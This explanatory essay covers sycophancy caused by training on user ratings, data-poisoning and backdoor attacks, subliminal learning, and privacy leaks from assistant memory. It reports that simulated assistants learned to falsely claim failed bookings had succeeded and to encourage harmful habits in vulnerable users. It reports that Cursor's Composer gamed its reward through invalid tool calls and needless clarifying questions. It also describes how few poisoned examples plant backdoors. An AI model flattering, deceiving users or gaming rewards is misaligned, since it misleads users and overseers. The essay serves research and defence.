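### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Researchers call this tendency to please or agree with users "sycophancy". By 27 April OpenAI had decided that the behaviour was unacceptable, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. The next day it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

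OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A fuller account published on 2 May 2025, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, said that the update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of memory and an additional reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been restraining sycophancy.

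Adding a reward based on user ratings can push a model towards flattery, as an invented example shows. Suppose the primary reward gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user ratings give them 0.4 and 0.9. If the primary reward has 80 per cent of the weight and user ratings have the rest, the frank answer scores higher overall, by 0.72 to 0.66. If the primary reward's share falls to 60 per cent, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.64, so training favours flattery even though the primary reward for each answer hasn't changed.

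OpenAI's tests did not stop the release of a sycophantic model. The model generally did well on automated tests of its behaviour, but none of the tests used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives different versions to different groups of users and compares the results, and the people who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the user data was favourable.

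The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault because its measures included users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI had just trained the model to improve those ratings, among other signals, and a model that wins approval by flattery will do well on a test that uses them.

OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process and said it would treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even when the metrics looked good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and long-term satisfaction, and to let volunteers try some versions early. These changes address the specific failure, but OpenAI didn't publish how much sycophancy would block a release, so outsiders can't check whether it keeps its promise.

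Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee quoted in *GPT 4o sycophancy post mortem*, thought any use of thumbs-up data was risky. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish an experiment that removed only the new reward. Its account suggests that user ratings probably contributed to the flattery but does not show how much.

### How much sycophancy comes from feedback

Recent work suggests that models are often sycophantic before preference training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three families of open models after each stage of training. It measured whether the models abandoned correct answers when a user objected, echoed users' opinions, or protected users' self-image when giving advice.

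After supervised fine-tuning, the models already showed at least 92 per cent of the sycophancy they showed after preference training. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points, and three of those four involved the OLMo 3 model family. Sycophancy fell in several of the other comparisons.

These results don't rule out the new reward as a cause of the GPT-4o update's flattery, because the open models did not learn from live ratings by hundreds of millions of people. But they show that removing user ratings is not enough to prevent it. A fine-tuning set built from chats that users liked could teach flattery before reinforcement learning begins.

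*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) finds that most preference data rewards agreement where agreement is appropriate. It traces the pressure towards sycophancy during training to the instructions given to the AI judges that score answers. Developers write those instructions, so they can correct them without collecting new feedback.

### Training on users who reward manipulation

Before the GPT-4o episode, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested how far optimising for approval could go. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model that already had safety training, and used other models to play the users. After each round of conversations, they trained the assistant on the simulated users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

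In one setting, users asked the assistant to book something, but the booking tool returned an error that they couldn't see. Users tended to give poor ratings when the assistant admitted the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. In a therapy-like setting, users wanted support for harmful habits, and the assistant learned to encourage them. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. It also appeared in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion weights.

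They then made most of the simulated therapy users reward good advice. Only 2 per cent still rewarded harmful encouragement, and their descriptions suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The assistant learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and encouraged their harmful habits, while giving the others appropriate advice. The effect did not depend on the wording that marked them as vulnerable.

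This kind of fault is hard to find by sampling. If a tester picks 100 users at random and 2 per cent of users are vulnerable, the chance of picking no vulnerable user is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent. Even if the sample includes two vulnerable users, their bad conversations barely affect the average. The model trained with 2 per cent vulnerable users scored no differently from the original model on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity.

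Adding safety examples didn't solve the problem, even when they made up as much as three-quarters of the training data. The model scored better on benchmarks but kept much of its harmful behaviour, so a developer could have mistaken a dangerous model for a safer one.

The researchers also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove conversations it classified as harmful before training. This often helped, though in the booking setting it stopped the lies but not the subtler discouragement, which GPT-4o-mini often missed. In the therapy and political settings, GPT-4o-mini removed many of the harmful conversations, but the assistant could still learn harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

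The simulated users were often easier to manipulate than real people would be, and the researchers chose settings where they expected problems, so we can't infer from the experiment how common such behaviour would be in a commercial assistant. But it shows that developers can't rely on feedback from a sensible majority of users to protect a vulnerable minority, because a model can learn to treat the two groups differently.

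### Users who teach a model on purpose

Tay's attackers could make it repeat abuse in public. In data poisoning, attackers instead supply data or feedback so that a later version of a model learns something unwanted. A user who can only rate answers might seem to have too little influence to do this, because the model writes the answers and many other people rate them too.

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that such a user can still change a model for everyone. In the simulation, the attacker could choose prompts and ratings but could not write the model's answers or alter the training program. In the main experiments, the researchers trained Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model, on 2,000 examples, 200 of them from the attacker. They then asked the model questions without using the attacker's prompts.

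| What the attacker taught | Rate before | Rate after, choosing between two answers | Rate after, open question |
|---|---|---|---|
| An imaginary animal exists | 5% | 51% or 65%, depending on the prompts | No lasting effect at this volume |
| A false item of financial news | 34% | 80.7% | No lasting effect at this volume |
| Code that skips a security check | – | 53% | 60% |

Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a developer who ran only that test would have missed the attack. The false news attack still succeeded 73 per cent of the time when about 100 poisoned examples were mixed with 10,000 ordinary ones. Success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and much less on their share of the data. Ordinary ratings failed to cancel the attack, probably because few were about the same subject.

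False claims were much harder to implant in open answers. With 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, the model repeated the claim in only 16 per cent of its answers. Insecure code was easier, perhaps because the model could already write it and training only had to make it more likely. Direct preference learning also proved less vulnerable, with rates of 11 per cent for two-choice questions and 5 per cent for open ones, although Hillel and colleagues call its results comparable. The attack hasn't been tested against the private safeguards of a commercial service.

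*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in pre-training. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights and tried to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. Here the trigger made the model write gibberish.

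Poisoning with 250 documents worked at every model size tested, even though the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training tokens. A hundred poisoned documents were not enough. The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data when the researchers fine-tuned models to obey harmful requests containing a trigger.

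250 bad chats may not be enough to teach a large assistant every kind of bad habit. A rare trigger appears nowhere in the clean data, so no clean example teaches the model to respond to it differently, but flattery or abuse in ordinary conversation would compete with many examples of normal behaviour. Continued training on clean text also gradually weakened a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. Still, developers should not assume that a growing dataset makes a fixed number of poisoned examples harmless.

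### Choosing and capping feedback

If the number of bad examples matters, the obvious defence is to limit how many one person can supply. The limit should be a fixed number, because a percentage cap grows with the dataset. A 1 per cent cap would allow one user 100,000 ratings in a collection of ten million. With a cap of five ratings per account, an attacker who needs 100 ratings must control 20 accounts.

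Hillel and colleagues did not test a cap, and opening 20 accounts is easy, so a developer would also need to look for groups of accounts that ask about the same unusual subject and rate the answers in the same direction. Training with user-level differential privacy, described above, would put a mathematical limit on each account's influence, but it wouldn't prevent one person from using several accounts.

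Developers can also leave out ratings where approval is a poor guide to an answer's quality, such as those from conversations about medical decisions or for answers where the user's prompt told the assistant what to say. This loses some useful information, because a person who gives a medical answer a thumbs-down may have found a dangerous mistake. The developer could send that rating to an expert instead of training on it directly.

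Caps and account checks do not help when many honest people each reward flattery a few times. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, the vulnerable users were not attackers and did not need to vote unusually often. In such cases, the developer has to change what a vote can reward.

### Separating style from facts

Developers could let users' ratings affect only an answer's style. A program could check whether code runs, and developers could check factual claims with experts or against reliable documents. They would then use ratings only to choose between answers that had passed those checks. In the earlier example of the reassuring note, the woman could choose a warmer tone, but her choice would not reward a false statement about her sister's scan.

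Preference training can change a model's factual answers as well as its tone, so developers cannot rely on it alone to keep the two separate. When Hillel and colleagues put false answers into the preference data, bypassing the limits on an ordinary user, the model chose the falsehood in 97 per cent of two-choice questions and repeated it in 93 per cent of open ones.

Training a model on style can affect its accuracy, even when nobody rates its answers for facts. *From Preference Data to Personalization* summarises work by Ibrahim and colleagues, which found that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. Developers should therefore retest factual accuracy even after training only on tone. In some judgements, style is also hard to separate from content. When someone asks whether to leave a job, for example, how gentle or blunt the answer is affects which risks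 it includes.

### Limiting drift from a reference model

Developers can also rely on the penalty, mentioned earlier, that keeps a new model close to a reference model, often the version from which training started. A common form of the goal is to maximise

average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ reference model).

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two models' probabilities differ. The developer chooses β, the strength of the penalty. If training reaches the best possible result, each answer's probability is proportional to its probability under the reference model multiplied by e^(reward/β).

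Suppose the reference model chooses between two answers and gives the flattering one 1 per cent of the time, but users' ratings make that answer's reward one point higher. With a penalty weight of β = 1, the odds of flattery rise by a factor of 2.7, and the new model flatters about 2.7 per cent of the time. With β = 0.2, the odds rise by a factor of e⁵, or about 148, and the model flatters 60 per cent of the time. The stronger penalty prevents most of the increase in flattery, but it would limit an equally well-rewarded improvement just as much.

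The training methods used by Hillel and by Williams and their colleagues both penalised the model for diverging from a reference model, but the unwanted behaviour still emerged. The penalty limits how much a model changes but does not distinguish good changes from bad ones.

Repeated updates weaken the penalty for moving away from the reference model further if each new model becomes the next reference. With β = 1 and a reward difference of 1 in every update, ten updates multiply the odds of flattery by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The model would then flatter more than 99 per cent of the time, even though each new model had stayed close to the one before. A developer can avoid this by keeping an older, well-tested model as the reference.

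### Scoring data for the traits it would teach

Limits on feedback don't reveal which conversations would teach a model a bad trait, but developers can look for them using the model's activations, the numbers it calculates while processing text. To find the direction in those numbers that corresponds to a trait such as sycophancy, developers have the model produce answers with and without the trait, then take the difference between the two groups' average activations. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that this difference is called a persona vector and that software can derive it from a plain description of the trait.

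Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, describe how to score a training example with such a vector:

score = v · (a(training answer) − a(model's own answer)).

Here v is the persona vector and a(…) stands for the average activations on an answer to the same prompt. For example, if v is (0.6, 0.8) and the activations are (2, 1) for the training answer and (1, 0.5) for the model's own, the difference is (1, 0.5) and the score is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1. A high score means the training answer shows more of the trait than the model's own answer does, so training on it would probably strengthen the trait.

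Kowal and colleagues tested this and related methods on two open models with about 7 and 8 billion weights. Half the examples in each set they used were harmful, such as bad medical advice or insecure code. Removing the highest-scoring examples before training substantially reduced the unwanted trait, and training on only those examples strengthened it. The full method took 142 seconds per 1,000 examples, so a million chats would take about 39 hours. A simpler version, which doesn't generate the model's own answer, took 57 seconds per 1,000, or about 16 hours for a million. An older method, which estimates each example's effect on the weights, took 1,161 seconds per 1,000, or about 13 days for a million.

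The researchers also tested the methods on real post-training conversations and report that the simple scores performed competitively. Real conversations are a harder test than datasets where half the examples are plainly bad, because users rarely label flattery and some praise is deserved.

Sycophancy may be particularly hard to filter out. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) used a similar method to rank preference examples by how closely they matched the change in a model's behaviour. Removing the top 60,000 did not reduce sycophancy. In earlier work, removing 30,000 examples eliminated 63 per cent of a different fault, in which irrelevant text made a model comply with a request. Sycophancy was probably harder to remove because it came from small effects spread across many examples.

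A persona vector can also detect only a trait that somebody thought to look for. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) makes this point about its own screen, which covers eight traits and would not flag a dataset that taught a different one. Scoring is therefore more useful for catching known problems, such as flattery, than for finding new ones.

### Inoculation prompting

Sometimes a developer wants to keep training examples that contain an unwanted trait because they also teach something useful. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, found that a model learns less of the trait if an instruction asking for it is added to these examples before training. Developers then leave the instruction out when people use the finished model.

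In their simplest experiment, every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary training taught GPT-4.1 to do both. When the researchers put "You always speak in Spanish" before the training examples, the model answered new questions in English but still often used capitals. When they used an instruction about capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish and almost never used capitals.

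This is probably because the instruction already makes Spanish likely, so training changes the model's general behaviour less. By the same reasoning, a developer could put "You flatter the user" before flattering but otherwise useful chats. Tan and colleagues did not test that on live user ratings.

They did test more serious faults. Training a model on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly on unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced this effect with three different training sets. The models still learned the narrow habit, so a developer who trained a model on insecure code would still find that it wrote insecure code.

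The method also weakened a backdoor even when the researchers did not name its trigger or identify the poisoned examples. They did have to state in the instruction that the assistant was evil only when an unusual token appeared, or at least that its behaviour changed with such a token. Simply calling the assistant evil had much less effect. A developer therefore needs to suspect what kind of attack the data contains.

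Inoculation doesn't remove everything the model learned. An instruction such as "You write insecure code" could still bring out broader bad behaviour in the finished model, even though the instruction had not appeared in training. A user might trigger this behaviour by accident. Inoculation also sometimes interfered with the behaviour the researchers wanted to teach. For example, GPT-4.1 learned to write in capital letters less well when they inoculated it against writing in Spanish.

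*Shifting the Gradient* (2026) compared inoculation with adding a persona vector to the model's activations during training, so that training shifts the weights less towards the trait. Both methods protected models that had not already learned the trait, but adding the vector worked far better on models that had. Inoculation may therefore come too late if a developer discovers a model's flattery only after several updates.

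### Traits that survive filtering

Filtering looks for visible signs of a trait, but models can pass on traits through text that shows none. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) repeated an experiment on this effect, which Cloud and colleagues named subliminal learning in 2025. The researchers told a "teacher" model to love a particular animal or person, then had it continue lists of numbers. After removing everything except correctly formatted numbers, they fine-tuned a "student" copy of the same original model on 10,000 of these lists.

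Student models trained on numbers generated by a teacher model often acquired the teacher's preference. Qwen2.5-7B named Donald Trump in about 78 per cent of its answers about politicians after training on numbers from a teacher that favoured him, compared with about 0.06 per cent for a control student trained on numbers from an ordinary copy of the model. A simple classifier could barely distinguish a biased teacher's numbers from ordinary ones, so inspecting the training data would have done little to reveal the preference.

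The effect was weaker when the teacher produced chess moves and almost absent in the model Ministral 8B, and some animals became less popular with the student.

Subliminal learning is strongest when teacher and student share a base model, the model that pre-training produces. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) suggests that the signal relies partly on features specific to one model. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student became 16.8 percentage points better at counting letters after training on unrelated answers from a more skilled copy of itself. A student with a different base scored 9.5 per cent, about the same as its control's 9.3 per cent.

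However, a shared base is not strictly necessary. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested many combinations of small models. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97 per cent of students developed a stronger preference than every control, with a median increase among them of 35 percentage points. When the two models had different starting weights and saw the pre-training data in a different order, only 19 per cent of students exceeded every control, by a median of 0.8 points.

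Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) links it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to the weights. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, and it also depended on the surrounding text. One student named the wolf in 50 per cent of its answers when the standing instruction matched the one used in training, but in only 13 per cent without that instruction, close to the original 9 per cent. Tang and colleagues did find transfer when they trained all the weights of a small model, so Nief and colleagues' title is too general, but their results suggest that a hidden preference may often not appear in normal use.

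These experiments apply more to the assistant's side of a chat than to the user's, because the user's words don't come from a copy of the model. If a developer withdraws a flattering version but trains its successor on that version's harmless-looking answers, the flattery might return. Synthetic chats, which help protect privacy, carry the same risk if a flattering model writes them. It would be safer to generate them with a version that has passed the behavioural tests, and to test the new model too.

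### Testing models that change several times a day

Most developers retrain on user feedback only occasionally, but Cursor does it continuously. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the company trains Composer, a model that carries out longer coding tasks. Cursor collects billions of tokens from user interactions, turns users' reactions into rewards, adjusts the model's weights, then tests and releases the new version. The cycle takes about five hours.

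This speed matters because training works best on answers from the current version of the model, and older answers become less useful with each update. Training on real use also avoids a weakness of simulation, since companies can simulate a programmer's computer far more easily than the programmer's behaviour.

In an A/B test, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28 per cent, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent. The gains are useful but modest, and the measures may overlap with the rewards Cursor trained on.

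Composer also found ways to earn reward without doing better work, which researchers call reward hacking. Cursor originally discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid request to a tool, such as one that reads files. Composer learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, because it then avoided the penalty for failing. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid requests as failures.

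In another case, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it lost no reward for code it hadn't written. Each question looked reasonable, but the share of conversations with edits fell sharply. Cursor noticed the drop through monitoring and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live use makes such tricks harder to sustain, since people who need working code will complain. This is persuasive for faults that programmers can see, but less so for a security hole that nobody notices for a year. Nor would complaints have protected the simulated travellers who believed that their bookings had succeeded. Learning directly from users is easier to justify where the result can be checked independently, as with code that must pass tests, than in conversations about someone's health or relationships.

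Cursor runs its tests before releasing each version and looks for significant declines. Tests for an assistant should include the faults that users' approval tends to hide. A tester could send the same question from two invented users, one confident and one dependent on the assistant, and compare the advice. The tester could also make a tool request fail and check whether the assistant admits it, or object to a correct answer and see whether the assistant gives in. The questions should resemble those in the training data, because Williams and colleagues found that general benchmarks missed the behaviour their model had learned from that data.

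Developers who update a system frequently also need to compare each update with a version older than the previous one. Suppose each update makes flattering answers 0.1 percentage points more common, and the test rejects only increases of more than one point over the previous version. Every update would pass, but after 100 updates, or about three weeks at one update every five hours, flattery would be ten points more common. A test against a fixed version from before the first update would reject the eleventh update.

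## What may a system remember about one person and mention later?

When a developer trains a model on someone's chats, whatever the model learns can reach everyone who uses it. Persistent memory stores facts outside the model's weights and normally retrieves them only in the same user's conversations. But assistants also write emails, fill in forms and deal with other companies' software for their users, so a fact someone shared in one setting can end up in a message to the wrong person.

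### From a chat to a stored memory

OpenAI launched ChatGPT's first memory system in April 2024. During a chat, the model calls a tool that saves a sentence such as "User is 12 weeks pregnant" to a list kept with the account. In the simplest design, the software gives the model the whole list at the start of the user's next conversation. Other designs search the stored material and insert only the passages that seem relevant.

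Users request few of these memories. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Das and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,050 memories that ChatGPT had saved for 65 people, who had obtained their data under European law and donated it. Of these memories, 84, or 4 per cent, followed an explicit request such as "remember this". The researchers identified requests by searching for set words, so they may have missed some.

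They also had GPT-4o classify the memories. It labelled 151 of them, or 7 per cent, as containing data that European law specially protects, most often about health. OpenAI said in its documentation that it trained ChatGPT not to save sensitive information unless asked. Even if all 84 requests had concerned sensitive subjects, ChatGPT would have saved at least 67 sensitive memories without a request. The counts of sensitive memories are approximate, because GPT-4o's labels matched those of human annotators only 73 per cent of the time.

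OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a different system, which the company began to introduce in June 2026. A background process builds a combined picture of the user from many chats and revises it over time. For example, it changes "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip. This keeps memories up to date, but an automatic update could be badly wrong about a pregnancy. If a woman told the assistant that her baby was due in May, then had a miscarriage and never mentioned it, the assistant might ask about the baby in June.

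### What users of ChatGPT and Claude can control

The table compares the controls in OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* with those in Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. Some controls vary by plan and region.

| | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the memory | A summary drawn from many sources, or an older list of saved memories | Short entries by topic, written during chats |
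| Sources | Chats, custom instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail | Chats and tasks that Claude carries out in the cloud |
| Health, religion and similar subjects | May appear if the user shares them | Not saved unless the user switches this on |
| What the user can inspect | A summary that may omit details | A list of all topics, each open to editing |
| Effect of deleting a chat | A separate saved memory may remain | Memories made from the chat remain |
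| Chat that adds nothing to memory | Temporary chat | Incognito chat, or an ordinary chat with memory off |

By default, Claude leaves health and some other subjects out of its memory, which gives a pregnant user more protection. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* gives a gluten allergy as an example of something a user might want to include. Claude never saves some details, such as government ID numbers and immigration status, even on request. However, paying users can have Claude search their old chats, so a pregnancy that never entered its memory could still come up. It is unclear whether the rule about "your health" covers someone else's, such as the cancer treatment of Hana, the sister in the earlier example.

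ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" option makes the assistant refer to a fact less often but does not delete its source. To remove a saved memory completely, the user must delete both the memory and the chat where she first shared the fact, then look for it in the summary, other chats, files and connected apps. The summary can omit things, so she can't use it to confirm that nothing is left. OpenAI may keep a log of the deleted memory for up to 30 days.

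Both companies let users keep a project's memory separate, but Anthropic no longer keeps it fully separate by default. In an earlier version of its help page, Anthropic said that each project had its own separate memory. Now Claude can use what it learns in a project in chats outside that project, unless the user switches off "Use account memory" for the project. Someone who discusses her pregnancy in a project about her health might reasonably expect Claude not to mention it in other chats.

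### Contextual integrity

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum developed a theory that helps decide which of these uses are proper, first in the article *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) and then in the book *Privacy in Context* (2009). On this view, a flow of information is proper when it fits the norms of the setting in which someone shared it. Judging a flow requires knowing five things: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information concerns), the type of information, and the condition under which it passes from sender to recipient. Nissenbaum calls this condition the transmission principle; examples are confidentiality and the subject's consent.

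Suppose a woman tells her assistant that she is 12 weeks pregnant, and the assistant remembers it. She later asks it to write to her doctor about a new medicine. The assistant should mention the pregnancy in the message, because the doctor needs to know about it to treat her safely and must keep it confidential.

The next day she asks the assistant to write to her manager asking for Friday off. The sender, subject and type of information are the same, but the recipient has power over her career, and by convention an employee chooses when to announce a pregnancy. The assistant should leave the pregnancy out. If she were asking for maternity leave, the message would need to mention it.

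A message to a travel agent is harder to judge. The agent doesn't need to know about the woman's pregnancy to book a hotel for next weekend, but the pregnancy matters for a long flight in her eighth month because airlines restrict travel late in pregnancy. The assistant could ask about the airline's rules without saying why, or ask the woman whether it may mention her due date.

A filter that removes health information would spoil the message to the doctor, and one that allows it would permit the disclosure to the manager. The theory explains why neither filter works, but it doesn't supply the norms. People disagree about them, and customs for software that acts on someone's behalf are still forming. The information may also be about someone other than the user. Hana might be content for her sister to know about her scan but object to a company storing it.

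### How often assistants disclose the wrong memories

*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that tests whether models make such distinctions. It contains ten fictional people, with an average of 147 details each about health, money, work, relationships and other areas of life. Each person has about 46 tasks, such as applying for a bank loan or negotiating with a landlord. For each task, the researchers gave the model all of the person's memories, asked it to write a complete message to the recipient and collected five responses.

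GPT-5 labelled each detail as necessary or inappropriate for each task while role-playing people with strong, moderate and weak concerns about privacy. The researchers kept a label only if it was the same in all three roles, which limited the test to fairly clear cases. An average task had about seven details to share and 84 to withhold. Another model, DeepSeek-R1, then checked which details appeared in the messages, counting a detail only if the message stated it in full.

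| Model | Details improperly disclosed at least once | Necessary details shared |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| o3 | 38.5% | 55.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.4% | 54.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | 52.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 56.9% | 46.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

In the middle column, a detail counts as disclosed if it appeared in any of the five responses to any task where the model should have withheld it, so the figures are not rates for a single message. GPT-5's rate rose from 0.1 per cent after one task with one response to 9.6 per cent after 40 tasks, and to 25.1 per cent with five responses to each task.

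Some disclosures were serious. One message to a company's benefits coordinator included a divorce case number, and another to a landlord disclosed that a nurse had lost her licence to practise. Models often picked the relevant area of life but shared too much from it. When writing to a financial aid office, GPT-5 shared 82 per cent of the necessary financial details and 14 per cent of the unnecessary ones.

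Larger Qwen models did better than smaller ones only up to a point. Stricter privacy instructions made GPT-5 disclose fewer inappropriate details but also leave out more necessary ones. Mireshghallah and colleagues see this as a fundamental trade-off. Their comparison of models gives that view less support, since GPT-5 did better on both measures than four of the other seven models.

The rates probably overstate the danger in some ordinary uses, because the fictional people had unusually eventful lives, the models could not ask questions, and nobody read the messages before they were sent. A system that declines to store health details also has fewer to disclose. But the rates may also understate the danger, because they exclude partial disclosures and disputed cases. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so current assistants may score differently.

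### When two agents talk to each other

An assistant that negotiates with another company's agent has more chances to disclose something, because the other agent can ask questions. In *Loose Lips*, Sharma, Hussain and colleagues (2026) turned the CIMemories tasks into 4,410 pairings of two agents. One agent, the sender, wrote on behalf of a fictional person, and the other played the doctor, landlord or other recipient. They tested seven open models as senders, ranging from 4 billion to 70 billion weights. They measured the share of inappropriate details disclosed during one conversation, so their percentages are much lower than those in the table above.

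Models that shared more of the details the task required generally also disclosed more inappropriate ones. Llama 3.1 8B shared 26 per cent of the necessary details and disclosed 0.9 per cent of the inappropriate ones, while Qwen3 4B shared 40 per cent and disclosed 3.6 per cent.

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, disclosed slightly more than versions that don't. The rate rose from 1.8 to 2.2 per cent for Qwen3 8B and from 3.6 to 4.0 per cent for Qwen3 4B. The larger model also shared 19 per cent more of the necessary details when it reasoned, so it may just have shared more information overall. In CIMemories, by contrast, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model made fewer improper disclosures when it reasoned, with little effect on its task performance. These results don't justify a general rule that reasoning harms privacy.

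Longer conversations increased disclosure for some models. The rate for the 4-billion-weight Qwen model rose from about 1.6 per cent after one turn to 4.9 per cent after six, but the rate for the 8-billion-weight model hardly changed. For almost every model, the rate per turn peaked in the first or second turn and then declined, so even a short conversation includes the riskiest turns.

The researchers also tried an instruction, based on contextual integrity, that told both agents to consider the sender, the recipient and the task before including a personal detail. They report that it reduced disclosure by 61 per cent on average, with almost no drop in task completion. That average is hard to reconcile with their figures for individual models. In six-turn conversations, disclosure fell by 43 per cent for the smaller Qwen model and 16 per cent for the larger one, and it rose slightly for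 Llama 3.1 8B. Such an instruction is easy to add and worth including, but a developer can't rely on it alone.

### Memories that influence an answer without appearing in it

These benchmarks look for facts stated in a message. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2026) showed that a fact can also leave traces in a message that never mentions it. The researchers gave eight commercial models a secret number to protect and asked them to do unrelated, harmless tasks. All the models refused direct requests for the number. The researchers then trained a separate program, a decoder, to guess the number from patterns in each model's ordinary answers.

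With the best combination of prompts and decoder, the program recovered every two-digit secret in the test from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For four-digit secrets, it was right 82 per cent of the time with Claude Opus 4.6, compared with once in 10,000 attempts for guessing. But it never did better than chance at four digits with GPT-5.4 nano or Grok 4.1 Fast.

The likely cause is that models avoid the value they are told to protect. If a model told to hide a 7 writes fewer 7s than usual in other lists of numbers, someone could infer the secret from the shortage. The models that avoided the value most also leaked most. Telling a model to protect a particular value may therefore create the pattern that exposes it.

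The researchers then tested 15 facts from the CIMemories profiles, such as whether a person had a health condition. Their classifier, given ordinary messages from Claude Opus 4.6, detected 64 per cent of the facts that were in memory but also reported about 32 per cent of those that were not. A judge that looked only for stated or implied facts detected 8 per cent, with false alarms in 2.4 per cent of cases. At the same false-alarm rate, the classifier detected 14 per cent. The leak is real but modest, and exploiting it requires many sample messages from the same model. An insurer that corresponds with thousands of people's assistants could collect these messages more easily than a neighbour could.

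A boundary on memory therefore needs to cover influence as well as disclosure. A memory influences a message if the message would have been different without it, whether or not a reader can tell why. If the assistant books the pregnant woman a trip with short flights and no wine tasting, it hasn't mentioned her pregnancy, but an experienced travel agent might guess. She may want her pregnancy to influence the trip, but she would probably not want it to make the assistant draft a less ambitious application for promotion.

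ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" option mainly limits what ChatGPT discloses, since the source remains available. A list of sources under an answer helps the user notice what influenced it, but OpenAI warns that the list may be incomplete. ChatGPT may also use remembered details in web searches, which could send them to a search company. *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models apply a user's stored preferences in messages where they don't belong. For example, someone who likes jokes in her own chats would not want them in a letter to a court.

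### Has privacy research concentrated on the wrong problem?

Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers pay too much attention to memorised training data. They say personal information can also get out when companies expose stored chats, agents pass on private context, models infer facts that nobody stated, or search tools gather scattered details about one person. They reviewed 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from 2016 to 2025 and found that 92 per cent dealt with either memorisation or cryptographic protection for chats. Fewer than 8 per cent dealt with agents' disclosures, inference or the gathering of public details.

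The 92 per cent figure does not show how much of the research concerned memorisation alone, and cryptographic protection for chats addresses one of the dangers they say matters. Assistants with persistent memory also did not exist for most of the decade, so few researchers could have studied them. Counting only the last two years would test current priorities more fairly.

A defender of memorisation research could add that memorisation is harder to fix, since deleting a fact from a model's weights is harder than deleting a stored note. The research also produced tools that apply to memory. For instance, researchers measure counterfactual memorisation by comparing outputs with and without a fact, and the same comparison shows a memory's influence.

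For a person's own chats, however, Mireshghallah and Li are probably right that the everyday risk lies more in memory systems than in training. Researchers usually fail to extract a detail that a model saw only once in training, even when they try hard. A memory system stores the same detail in readable form and is designed to retrieve it, so an ordinary request to write an email can lead to an improper disclosure without any attacker. Neither side has good counts of people harmed, which would be better evidence than counts of papers.

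### Keeping memories apart

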